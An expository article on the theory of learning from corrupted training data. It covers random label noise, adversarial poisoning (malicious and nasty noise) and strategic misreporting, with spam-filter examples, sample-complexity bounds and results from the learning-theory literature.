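# Learning from Corrupted Training Data: Tolerating Noise, Resisting Poisoning and Deterring Manipulation

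## Random, adversarial and strategic errors in training data

Machine learning algorithms search for a rule that fits a set of examples, each labeled with an answer. When some of the answers are wrong, the rule can be wrong too, and how wrong depends a good deal on where the errors came from. Annotators get tired and click the wrong box. Attackers plant false examples on purpose. People who supply data often care what the algorithm will do with it, which gives them a reason to distort what they report. Research on corrupted training data covers all three kinds of error and draws on statistics, computer security and economics. It is about as old as the mathematical theory of learning. Leslie Valiant set out the standard model of learning in 1984. A year later, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, he proposed a version in which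 a malicious adversary corrupts the data.

### From labelled examples to a rule

A spam filter can learn from a training set of messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. Each example pairs an input (the message) with a label (the mark), and learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. In a simple case, the filter uses only the number of suspicious words in a message, which runs from 1 to 10, and every rule available to it has the form "spam if there are at least t suspicious words". These rules make up its hypothesis class, which has eleven members, from t = 1 (everything is spam) to t = 11 (nothing is spam).

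A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For yes-or-no labels, the loss is usually 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. In regression, where the rule predicts a quantity, the loss is commonly the absolute difference between prediction and label, or the square of that difference. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the rule in the class with the smallest average loss on the training set.

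Without a limit on the class, a learner can overfit, as the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes. A filter that memorised every message marked as spam and let everything else through would have no loss on the training set but would miss every new piece of spam. The standard protection is to fix a restricted class before looking at the data.

Valiant's model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, says what success means. The learner names an error level ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the rule it returns must err on less than a share ε of new cases, whatever distribution the cases come from. For a finite class that contains a perfect rule, the number of examples this takes follows in a few lines. Call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one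 random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the class holds |H| rules, the chance that any bad one fits the whole training set is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Pushing that below δ gives

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For the eleven thresholds, with ε at 5% and δ at 1%, 141 messages are enough.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so we measure their complexity by the VC dimension (d), named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead of by counting rules. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because a suitable t can put any single message on either side, but no t marks a message with three suspicious words as spam and one with eight as legitimate. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and upright rectangles in the plane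 have d = 4. In these cases d equals the number of parameters in the rule, but *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class of sine curves with one parameter and infinite d. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as d/ε, or as d/ε² when no rule in the class is perfect and the learner only has to come within ε of the best one.

The short derivation above assumes that every label is correct. One false label invalidates it, because the correct rule then disagrees with an example and some wrong rule may fit better. The corruption rate (η) is the share of training examples that are wrong or under an adversary's control.

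These errors all arise at the training stage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, which is an attack on training data, from evasion, where an attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. People also alter their own inputs to win a favourable decision, for instance by opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan. Podimata (2025) surveys that problem in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and treats the misreporting of training labels as a different one.

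### One training set, corrupted three ways

Ten messages contain from one to ten suspicious words, and under the correct rule, a message with six or more is spam. In each corrupted version below, two labels are false, so η is 20%. S stands for spam, L for legitimate, and bold type marks the false labels.

| Suspicious words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Threshold ERM picks | Spam let through |
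|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | S | 6 | none |
| Random errors | L | **S** | L | L | L | S | S | S | **L** | S | 6 | none |
| Adversarial errors | L | L | L | L | L | S | **L** | **L** | S | S | 9 | three messages |
| Strategic errors | L | L | L | L | L | **L** | **L** | S | S | S | 8 | two messages |

The random errors fell on messages 2 and 9 by chance. The correct threshold now disagrees with two labels, and every other threshold disagrees with at least three, so ERM still finds the correct one. This was partly luck, since a flip on message 6 would have moved the threshold to 7. With ten thousand messages, luck matters little because the flips land on every word count at the same rate, and as long as that rate is below one half, most labels at each count stay correct.

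In the adversarial case, a spammer who wants the filter to fail can see the whole training set, knows how the filter learns and may switch any two labels. He switches the labels of messages 7 and 8. The correct threshold now disagrees with two labels, while a threshold of 9 disagrees only with the label of message 6, so ERM picks 9. Three pieces of spam get through although he switched only two labels, because he needed to switch only a majority of the labels between the correct threshold and 9.

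Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, analyzes the same trick for larger samples. The rules he considers classify bit strings by their number of 1s. An adversary who can alter slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the training set flips a bare majority of the labels in a chosen region. Given enough data, ERM then returns a rule with error of at least ε.

Much of the damage an adversary does comes from choosing which examples to corrupt. Diochnos uses this choice to distinguish poisoning from noise. Under noise, chance decides which examples can be corrupted, whereas a poisoner chooses them, up to a budget. If chance picks the examples and the adversary can only set their labels, ERM over a finite class that contains the correct rule tolerates any η below one half. It needs no more data than the standard guarantee for random flips requires, because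 any label the adversary leaves alone is correct. Adversaries who can also change the inputs are much harder to tolerate. Theorists call this malicious noise when chance picks the examples and nasty noise when the adversary does.

A purchasing clerk makes the strategic errors. Messages 6 and 7 are bulk offers from suppliers, which company policy counts as spam but she likes to receive. She controls the labels on her own mail and knows roughly how the filter uses them, so she marks both messages as legitimate. This moves the threshold to 8 and lets through message 8, which is a scam. The spammer wanted that message to get through, but the clerk would rather the filter caught it, because she has to read the same inbox. If the company let her keep a private list of approved senders, she would have no reason to mislabel anything, though the spammer would still have a reason to corrupt the training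 data.

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives a simpler, numerical example. Two people each report a number, and the algorithm returns the number with the smallest squared loss, which is the average. Their true values are 2 and 0, so honest reports give 1, which is 1 away from the first person's value. If that person reports 4 instead, the average becomes 2, the result he or she wanted. No outside fact determines which of the two is right. In this model, each supplier has a private view of the correct labels, the learner tries to satisfy the suppliers on average, and an error is a gap between what a supplier believes and reports.

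Dekel and colleagues also gave examples from real systems. Search companies hired people to score web pages for given queries and trained their ranking functions on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might mark the car maker's site unfairly low to lift the pages about the cat, and a car enthusiast who expected this might mark it unfairly high. The Spanish fashion chain Zara predicted weekly demand partly from requests by store managers, whose pay depended heavily on sales in their own shops, which gave them a clear incentive to exaggerate. In an account of that system quoted by Dekel and colleagues, Caro and colleagues wrote that they "believe" managers often asked for more than they needed when they suspected the warehouse was short of a popular item. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, cite the same account as "ample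 evidence" that many managers did so. That is stronger than the quoted sentence, which reports a belief and gives no measurement.

### Tolerating errors and deterring them

Dekel and colleagues used these cases to distinguish their work from earlier research, which looked for algorithms that tolerate random or adversarial noise. They wanted algorithms that "discourage the strategic addition of noise". The whole subject is organised around this distinction between tolerance and deterrence. Designing for tolerance means taking the corrupted training set as given and finding out how good a rule can still be learned from it. To deter manipulation, a designer takes the suppliers' wishes as given and chooses the learning rule, or payments attached to it, so that each supplier does best by reporting honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no supplier can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

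The case for deterrence began as a criticism of the random and adversarial noise models. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, call random noise "too benign" and adversarial noise "too pessimistic", and place strategic noise between them. Random noise is benign because it treats all examples alike. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can, after some modification, still reach any desired accuracy under random noise at any rate bounded away from one half. That guarantee is of little use when someone concentrates the errors on examples of their choosing.

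In several adversarial models, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate much below η, however much data it has. Chen and colleagues observe that the adversarial approach generally leads to negative results. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a good reason to study it anyway: a learner that succeeds against an adversary will succeed against any other source of examples. The drawback is that the analysis prepares for a saboteur even when the supplier is a shop manager who wants a few more coats. The manager's aim is limited, and the designer can take it into account when setting incentives. Tolerating corruption does not make the data clean, but Chen and colleagues argue that the learner may obtain uncontaminated data if the incentives are aligned and the model's assumptions about the suppliers hold.

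Strategic errors are a middle ground between random and adversarial ones in motive, but a self-interested supplier can still do serious damage without intending to. Hossain and Shah study what happens when suppliers manipulate ordinary regression algorithms and reach a state where nobody gains by changing their own report. For a least-squares fit of a single number, the squared error in that state can exceed the honest optimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of suppliers, even if only one of them is strategic. This is a worst-case result.

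The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. Tolerance assumes a cap on η, which is plausible when a few accounts out of thousands are hostile, but much less so when everyone who supplies data has the same motive. If stock is short, for example, all the store managers have reason to inflate their requests, and η may approach 1. Dekel and colleagues defend their programme on these grounds, arguing that without honest reports everyone might misreport at once and leave the learning problem ill-defined.

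Deterrence can work even when every supplier of training data is tempted to misreport, but the designer has to know roughly what the suppliers want. Hossain and Shah observe that most regression algorithms in practical use are not strategyproof, and Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, point out that requiring strategyproofness reduces accuracy even in simple problems. Deterrence also does not prevent random or adversarial errors. A clerk with no reason to lie will still sometimes click the wrong box, and a spammer who wants the filter to fail would not do better by reporting honestly.

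## Learning when labels are flipped at random

Random classification noise flips each label independently with the same probability η, below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988) defined this model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* and illustrated it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Occasionally a search misses a hidden stash or finds contraband that someone else put in an innocent traveller's bag. These mistakes don't depend on how the traveller looks, so a large enough sample can average them out.

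### Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements

A rule with true error e disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. Together these make

η + e(1 − 2η).

When each label is flipped with probability η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. Random flips shrink the differences in disagreement between rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, but don't change the rules' order while η is below 0.5. At η = 0.5 the differences vanish because the labels are completely random.

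Angluin and Laird therefore proposed choosing the rule that disagrees least with the noisy sample, which is ERM. How much data this takes depends on the size of the gap. A rule with error of ε or more disagrees at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the correct rule. If the sample measures every rule's disagreement rate to within half that gap, no bad rule can come first. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a larger mismeasurement for any one rule at no more than 2e^(−mε²(1−2η)²/2). Adding this up over all |H| rules and keeping the total below δ gives the bound, here in the form that Diochnos proves:

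m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

where η_b is an upper limit on η that the learner knows. The last column below applies it to the eleven spam thresholds, with ε at 5%, δ at 1% and η_b equal to η.

| Noise rate η | Disagreement of a perfect rule | Disagreement of a rule with 10% error | Gap | Messages that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 8 points | about 9,600 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 6 points | about 17,100 |
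| 40% | 40% | 42% | 2 points | about 154,000 |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | 1 point | about 616,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none | no number |

With clean labels, 141 messages were enough, but noise accounts for only part of the difference. Even with η_b at zero, this formula would give about 6,200, because it divides by ε² where the clean bound divides by ε. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later removed the extra factor. The same improvement holds for some infinite classes, including halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the input's attributes with a threshold. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed to learn halfspaces grows as d/((1 − 2η)²ε). Laird also showed that, if computing time is unlimited, the classes learnable under this noise are exactly those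 with finite VC dimension, the same ones as without noise.

The learner does not have to know η_b in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with at least as many, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries a limit of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. It stops when the lowest disagreement rate is below the current limit by a set margin. If η is 0.2, the first limit fails because it requires a rate under 1/8, and the second succeeds because it requires a rate under 5/16. For the eleven thresholds, these two rounds use about 1,400 messages. The resulting limit is loose, however, and setting η_b to 3/8 raises the main bound from 17,100 messages to about 98,500.

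### When the search takes too long

Some rules call a message spam if it has all of a chosen set of attributes, such as a link, an unknown sender and a request for money. With 100 attributes to choose from, there are 2^100 such AND rules. The bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so at 20% noise about 166,000 examples are enough to identify a good rule. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is much harder here than with eleven thresholds, which are easy to check one by one.

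Angluin and Laird proved this search hard by showing that it can solve vertex cover, a well-known hard problem about networks. The problem is to place cameras at no more than k of a town's n junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end. In the equivalent learning problem, there is one attribute for each junction. For each junction, there is a positive example that has every attribute except that junction's. For each road, there are n + 1 identical negative examples that have every attribute except those of the road's two ends. An AND rule then corresponds to a choice of junctions for the cameras. Each junction in the rule causes one disagreement, with the positive example that lacks its attribute. Each road without a camera causes n + 1 disagreements, more than including every junction in the rule would. So a rule with at most k disagreements exists exactly when k cameras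 can cover every road.

Computer scientists call this puzzle vertex cover, and it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that lack them. The proof concerns the search for the best rule on an arbitrary set of labelled examples, but a learner can sometimes avoid that search. Angluin and Laird did so for a family of rules that includes the AND rules, by testing the parts of a rule separately. For example, if the correct rule requires a link, no message without a link is spam, so the share of these messages marked as spam will be close to the flip rate, η. If the rule does not require a link and many of these messages really are spam, the share will be clearly higher. The learner keeps the attributes for which the share is close to η. It can ignore an attribute that nearly every message has, since a mistake about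 it does little harm. The number of tests grows with the number of attributes, not the number of rules. The chosen rule may not have the fewest disagreements on the sample, but with high probability its true error is below ε.

### Learning from averages alone

That method relies on proportions in a large sample, never on a single example. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this idea into a general technique. In its statistical query model, the learner submits yes-or-no questions about labelled examples instead of seeing the examples themselves. A question might be whether a message contains the word "invoice" and has the label spam. The learner also submits a tolerance with each question, and it receives the share of cases for which the answer is yes, accurate to within that tolerance.

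The effect of noise on such averages is easy to work out. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let g be any function of the input. The correlation of g with the label is the average of g times the label, and flipping a label reverses the sign of that product. If the correct labels give a correlation c, noisy ones give

(1 − η)c − ηc = (1 − 2η)c.

At η = 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and dividing by 1 − 2η = 0.6 restores it. The division also magnifies sampling errors, so an error of 0.01 in the noisy average becomes about 0.017. To compensate, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's bound. Kearns's method applies the correction only to inputs whose label affects the answer to the question. If η is unknown, the method runs the learner with many closely spaced guesses for η and keeps the rule that disagrees least with the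 noisy data.

It follows that any class an efficient algorithm can learn from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise, for any noise rate below one half. For example, the usual way to learn an upright rectangle is to draw the smallest one that contains every positive example, but a single distant point mislabeled as positive can make that rectangle far too large. Kearns's version cuts each axis into thin intervals, measures the share of points in each interval that are positive, and places the edges where that share first rises clearly above zero. He found that "practically every" class then known to be efficiently learnable could be learned from statistical queries.

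The result also covers noise that comes in bursts. Kearns let an adversary fix a separate flip rate for each position in the sample, even 0 or 1, provided the average stays below one half and the adversary chooses before seeing any inputs. Shuffling the sample makes the bursts look almost like steady noise. Shuffling doesn't help if the correct rule changes over time, because old examples go out of date before the learner has enough of them to average. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves that in this case, even with a constant flip rate η, no algorithm can guarantee an error much closer to the optimum than √(nΔ/(1 − 2η)), where n is the number of attributes and Δ measures how fast the rule changes.

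### Parity functions

Kearns's method does not cover parity functions, an important class. A parity function labels an input of n bits by whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. With clean labels this is easy to learn. Each example gives a linear equation in the secret, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and school algebra solves the system once there are somewhat more than n equations. Noise makes some of the equations false, and solving the system compounds the errors because it involves adding equations together. At η = 0.2, a sum of ten equations is right only 50.3% of the time.

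Averages are useless here because any two different parity functions agree exactly half the time on uniformly random inputs. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 secret bits therefore matches the true labels no more often than a guess that includes none, so the learner cannot tell whether it is getting closer. Kearns proved that every possible query has this problem. If the secret subset of the n input bits is random, the variance of the query's true answer is at most 1/2^(n+2). With 100 bits, the answer typically varies by less than one part in a trillion, so the learner gets practically the same answer whatever the secret is.

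The obstacle is again computing time. There are 2^100 parity functions on 100 bits, as many as there are AND rules on 100 attributes, so the same 166,000 examples contain enough information at 20% noise. But no one has published an efficient way to extract it. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) uses in one of its arguments, takes less than exponential time but far more than polynomial. In November 2026 Diochnos still listed learning parities efficiently under random noise as a central open problem. Cryptographers have built several schemes on the assumption that this problem is hard.

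### Errors in the inputs

The noise discussed so far changes only the labels. Angluin and Laird warned that their results do not apply when a noisy transmission line also garbles the inputs, because the learner then sees examples from the wrong distribution. Kearns remarked that research on corrupted inputs had been much less successful at finding efficient algorithms.

Random errors in the inputs can prevent a learner from finding the right rule, however much data it has, even when every label is correct. Suppose each message has two attributes, an unknown sender and a link. Each is present in half of all messages, and the two match in 90% of them. Suppose also that messages from unknown senders are spam, and that the software misrecords the sender attribute at random 10% of the time but always records the link correctly. The recorded sender then differs from the label in 10% of messages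 because of recording errors, and the link independently differs from the label in 10% because the two attributes differ that often. If instead messages with links are spam, and the software misrecords the link 10% of the time but always records the sender correctly, the recorded data have exactly the same distribution. The learner therefore can't determine which rule is right. Since the two rules differ on 10% of messages, any rule it chooses has an error of at least 5% in at least one of the two cases.

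The learner has trouble because it doesn't know which attribute is unreliable. If the software misrecorded both attributes at the same rate, a new form of the formula for label noise would apply. The wrong attribute would differ from the label more often than the right one, so the learner could pick the better match. Goldman and Sloan proved in 1995 that an algorithm can learn AND rules when all attributes share one error rate below one half. They also proved that when each attribute has its own unknown error rate, random noise is nearly as harmful as malicious noise, in which an adversary replaces whole examples.

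These are worst cases, and results in practice can be better. Angluin and Laird cite 1986 experiments in which Quinlan varied the noise in each attribute and in the labels separately and found that label errors generally mattered more than attribute errors.

### Flip rates that vary from input to input

Some messages are harder to classify than others, so a realistic flip rate would depend on the input. Angluin and Laird gave an example in which ERM then picks the wrong rule, even though fewer than half the labels are false overall. Of all inputs, 10% are of type a and 90% are of type b, and the correct label for both is yes. The noise flips 60% of the labels on a and 48% on b. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the noisy labels, but a rule that assigns yes only to b disagrees with 47.2%, so ERM prefers it to the correct rule.

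This happens because the flip rate on a is above one half. Massart noise rules that out. Each input x has its own flip rate η(x), which the learner does not know, but none exceeds a cap η below one half. The correct rule then has the lowest expected disagreement again, and the amount of data needed stays moderate. But Kearns's correction no longer works, because there is no single factor to divide out. Suppose g matches the correct label on half of all inputs and gives the opposite label on the other half, so its true correlation is zero. If the noise flips no labels on the first half and 40% on the second, the measured correlation is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

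Most work on Massart noise concerns halfspaces. Efficient algorithms can learn them from clean labels and under a constant flip rate, but adversarial label errors make the problem intractable. Massart noise lies between a constant flip rate and adversarial errors, and for three decades nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could learn halfspaces under it. Robert Sloan raised the question in 1988 for OR rules, a simple kind of halfspace. Even when each label's chance of being flipped was capped at 1%, no known efficient algorithm was guaranteed to reach 49% error, barely better than guessing.

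Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all halfspaces and any distribution of inputs. It reaches an error of η + ε, measured on the noisy labels. The algorithm minimises a substitute loss that is easy to optimise. The expected loss at each input is (e − λ)d, where e is the candidate halfspace's error rate there, d is the input's distance from the candidate's boundary, and λ is set close to η. The correct halfspace has an error rate of at most η everywhere, so its total loss is about zero or lower, and the minimiser's is no higher. A total this low means that, beyond some distance from its boundary, the candidate errs on at most about a share η of the inputs, even if it does badly closer in. The algorithm finds that distance from the data, uses the candidate to classify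 the inputs beyond it, and repeats the process on the rest. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each used in its own region.

How good this guarantee is depends on the noise. If every label has the same flip rate, η is the best error possible on noisy labels. But if the cap is 20% and the average flip rate is only 1%, the correct halfspace has an error of 1%, while the algorithm's guarantee is just over 20%. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave strong evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better. They proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η, even when the best halfspace has an error close to zero. Although this result doesn't cover every conceivable algorithm, it covers nearly all known techniques. The main exception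 is the algebra that solves noiseless parity.

Both results allow any distribution of inputs. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, efficient algorithms can come within ε of the best possible error for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre. For other halfspaces the running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. These algorithms have no guarantee if the inputs are not Gaussian. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a check. Its algorithm finds a candidate halfspace, cuts the space into thin stripes parallel to the boundary, and tests whether the data in each stripe look sufficiently Gaussian and whether the labels are consistent with the candidate being nearly optimal. It then either rejects the data or returns a rule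 that, with high probability, is within ε of the best halfspace. This still takes quasi-polynomial time.

A varying flip rate is not always worse than a constant one. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, studied halfspaces in which one of the two classes is rare. If 1% of messages are spam and noise flips 20% of all labels, fewer than 4% of the messages marked as spam really are spam. The rest are ordinary messages from anywhere in the inbox, which don't help locate the boundary. Careful annotators make most of their mistakes near the boundary, so even their false labels help locate it. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that, with this kind of noise, averaging the inputs that have the rarer label gives the boundary's direction, even if labels right beside the boundary are almost random. With n attributes and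 a rare class that makes up about a fraction ε of the data, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to n/ε. The best algorithm known for constant noise needs about n/ε², which is a hundred times as many when ε is 1%.

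## How much adversarial corruption a learner can survive

Random label flips slow learning, but below a rate of one half they don't limit how accurate a rule can become. An adversary who replaces whole examples, inputs included, does impose a limit, which more data can't overcome. Theorists now know exactly where that limit lies for the two main models of such an adversary, malicious noise and nasty noise, but they know much less about how close an efficient algorithm can come to it.

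### Two games with an adversary

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, developed the theory of Valiant's malicious noise. The training set grows one example at a time:

1. An input arrives from the ordinary distribution, with its correct label.
2. A biased coin comes up heads with probability η.
3. On tails, the learner receives the example unchanged. On heads, the adversary replaces it with any input and any label.

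The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but can't foresee later inputs or coin tosses. Kearns and Li chose such a strong adversary because Valiant's model assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs, and to be consistent they did not want to assume that errors take a convenient form. They were also thinking of faulty hardware, which can corrupt data unpredictably.

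Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary choose which examples to corrupt:

1. All m examples arrive, correctly labelled.
2. The adversary looks at the whole set and picks the examples to replace. Their number must follow the same distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of the biased coin, so it is usually close to ηm.
3. The adversary puts any examples in their place.

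In both games, the learner sees only the finished training set, and its error is its average error on new, uncorrupted cases. (An adversary who knows the test case in advance poses a different problem.)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 training messages come from a scammer's domain, and η is 5%. Under malicious noise, the scammer gets to replace about 50 messages selected at random, and on average only one of them is from his domain. The other 19 stay in the training set, and he can only try to outnumber them with false examples. Under nasty noise, he chooses which messages to replace, so he can remove all 20 and still replace about 30 others. In effect, a malicious adversary can only add examples to a clean set, while a nasty one can also delete the most informative examples.

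### The limit under malicious noise

Valiant suspected that learning under malicious noise is "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li confirmed this by proving that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless the noise rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 10%, that limit is about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of all mail. Rule A classifies newsletters as spam, rule B classifies them as legitimate, and the rules agree on everything else. Whenever the coin gives the adversary a turn, he inserts a newsletter with the wrong label. In a training set of 1,100 messages with η = 1/11, he gets about 100 turns. The other 1,000 messages are clean, and 100 of them are newsletters.

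| Messages in the training set | If rule A is correct | If rule B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters marked as spam | 100, all clean | 100, all false |
| Newsletters marked as legitimate | 100, all false | 100, all clean |
| Other messages | 900, all clean | 900, all clean |

The learner receives the same data in both situations, so whichever label it gives newsletters will be wrong in one of them, and its error there will be 10%.

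In general, if the input on which the rules differ has probability ε, it appears with its correct label in a share ε(1 − η) of the training set and with the wrong label in a share η. The two situations look alike when

η = ε(1 − η), that is, when η = ε/(1 + ε).

An adversary with a higher η can lower the effective rate to exactly this value by supplying clean examples on some of his turns. Kearns and Li call this the method of induced distributions, because the correct rule, the ordinary distribution and the adversary together induce the distribution that the learner sees. Their version draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, but the argument is the same. It applies to nearly every class of interest, however much computing power or data the learner has.

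Random label flips at the same rate would do far less damage, because they would mislabel only about 10 of the 110 newsletters originally among the 1,100 messages. The adversary gets 100 mislabeled newsletters because he changes inputs as well as labels, and about 90 of the messages he replaces were not newsletters.

The limit is much lower for a learner that sees only positive examples. Suppose the learner must find which one of 100 attributes an input needs for the correct rule to accept it. Most positive examples have all 100 attributes. The rest, a share ε, each lack one of the 99 irrelevant attributes, with equal probability. The adversary adds inputs that lack only the relevant attribute. If it does so at a rate of about ε/99, all 100 kinds of incomplete input become equally common, and the learner can't tell from the data which attribute matters. To keep its error on positive examples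 below ε, the learner must accept at least one kind. If it accepts the wrong one, it may misclassify every negative example. A random choice is wrong one time in 100, so the limit applies to learners that must fail less often than that.

For AND rules on 100 attributes and an ε of 10%, this limits the tolerable corruption to about 0.1%, compared with 9.1% when the learner sees both positive and negative examples. The adversary here only mislabels negative examples as positive, so the same bound holds even for random classification noise.

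### What exhaustive search can achieve

With unlimited computing time, ERM reaches the limit. In a large sample, a rule with true error e disagrees with a share e of the clean examples, and these make up 1 − η of the training set. It therefore disagrees with at least e(1 − η) of the whole. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, a share of at most η. ERM can prefer the wrong rule only if e(1 − η) is no greater than η, so its error is at most

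η/(1 − η),

plus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. This is the limit η = ε/(1 + ε) solved for ε, so no learner that outputs a fixed rule can do better.

A nasty adversary can also delete examples that count against a wrong rule. If the rule disagrees with a share e of the original sample, deletions can reduce that to e − η, while insertions can make the correct rule disagree with a share η. ERM can then return a rule with an error of up to 2η. Again, no learner that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee a lower error. If newsletters make up 20% of mail and η is 10%, the adversary can change the labels of half of them, and the data look the same whichever rule is correct. Bshouty and colleagues proved that this limit of 2η holds for every non-trivial class, and that a polynomial number of examples is enough to reach any error above it if the class has finite VC dimension.

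In both arguments, the learner must give each input a single fixed label. If it can instead label each newsletter by coin toss, its expected error is halved in either situation. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines how much such randomised rules can reduce error in general. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Type of noise | Best fixed rule | With η = 10% | Best randomised rule | With η = 10% |
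|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | half of η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, any distribution | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

A randomised rule can therefore achieve an error of 10% under malicious noise at any rate up to about 16.7%, compared with 9.1% for a fixed rule. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked in 1999 whether this was possible with a reasonable amount of data. As Blanc recounts, their method reached 6/7 of the best fixed error, with no apparent way to run it efficiently. Blanc's algorithm reaches one half with on the order of d/ε² examples, where ε is now the sampling error. It keeps a weighted mixture of rules and repeatedly uses ERM, on a reweighted training set, to find the rule in the class that would make the current predictions look worst if it were correct. It then shifts the mixture towards that rule, and stops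 when no rule in the class makes the predictions look bad. This takes about 1/ε rounds. The final predictions combine majority votes among up to seven rules, because Blanc proved that no simple mixture of rules from the class is always good enough.

Randomness matters so much because the lower bounds put all the disagreement on a single common input. When no input is common, a learner can toss the coin once for each input and keep the result, which gives a fixed rule with nearly the same error. The figures for fixed rules are therefore too pessimistic for data such as photographs, which rarely repeat exactly.

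The last row of the table shows the value of clean unlabelled data. On the order of d/ε⁴ trustworthy unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, can replace a full description of the distribution. With them, the learner can notice when some type of input is suspiciously common in the training set, and so estimate how many examples the adversary must have changed if a given rule is correct. A spam filter might use an archive of mail that no outsider could tamper with. It is still not known whether an efficient algorithm can do this, even with ERM as a subroutine.

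### The price of working near the limit

Just below the malicious limit, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. In the newsletter example, the learner has to detect that the correct label is slightly more common than the false one. Let Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η be the distance from the limit. In a training set of m examples, the correct label leads by about mΔ. Roughly 2εm of the examples are newsletters, so the lead varies by chance by about √(2εm). The learner can detect the lead only when m is larger than about 2ε/Δ².

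*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves a general version of this. Apart from logarithmic factors, a learner that outputs a fixed rule needs at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples for any class of VC dimension d. With ε at 10%, raising η from 8% to 9% divides Δ by 12, which multiplies the first term by 144. ERM is not the most economical method in this range. Close to the limit it needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, and for sufficiently rich classes there are distributions on which another algorithm outperforms it.

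### What efficient algorithms can achieve

ERM must find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, which is easy for some classes. If a rule depends only on how many attributes an input has, as the spam thresholds do, the learner can take a majority vote at each count. Either the minority labels or the majority labels at that count are false, so the minority never outnumbers the corrupted examples there. The learned rule therefore disagrees with no more examples than the adversary corrupted. Kearns and Li proved that this method tolerates any η up to ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit.

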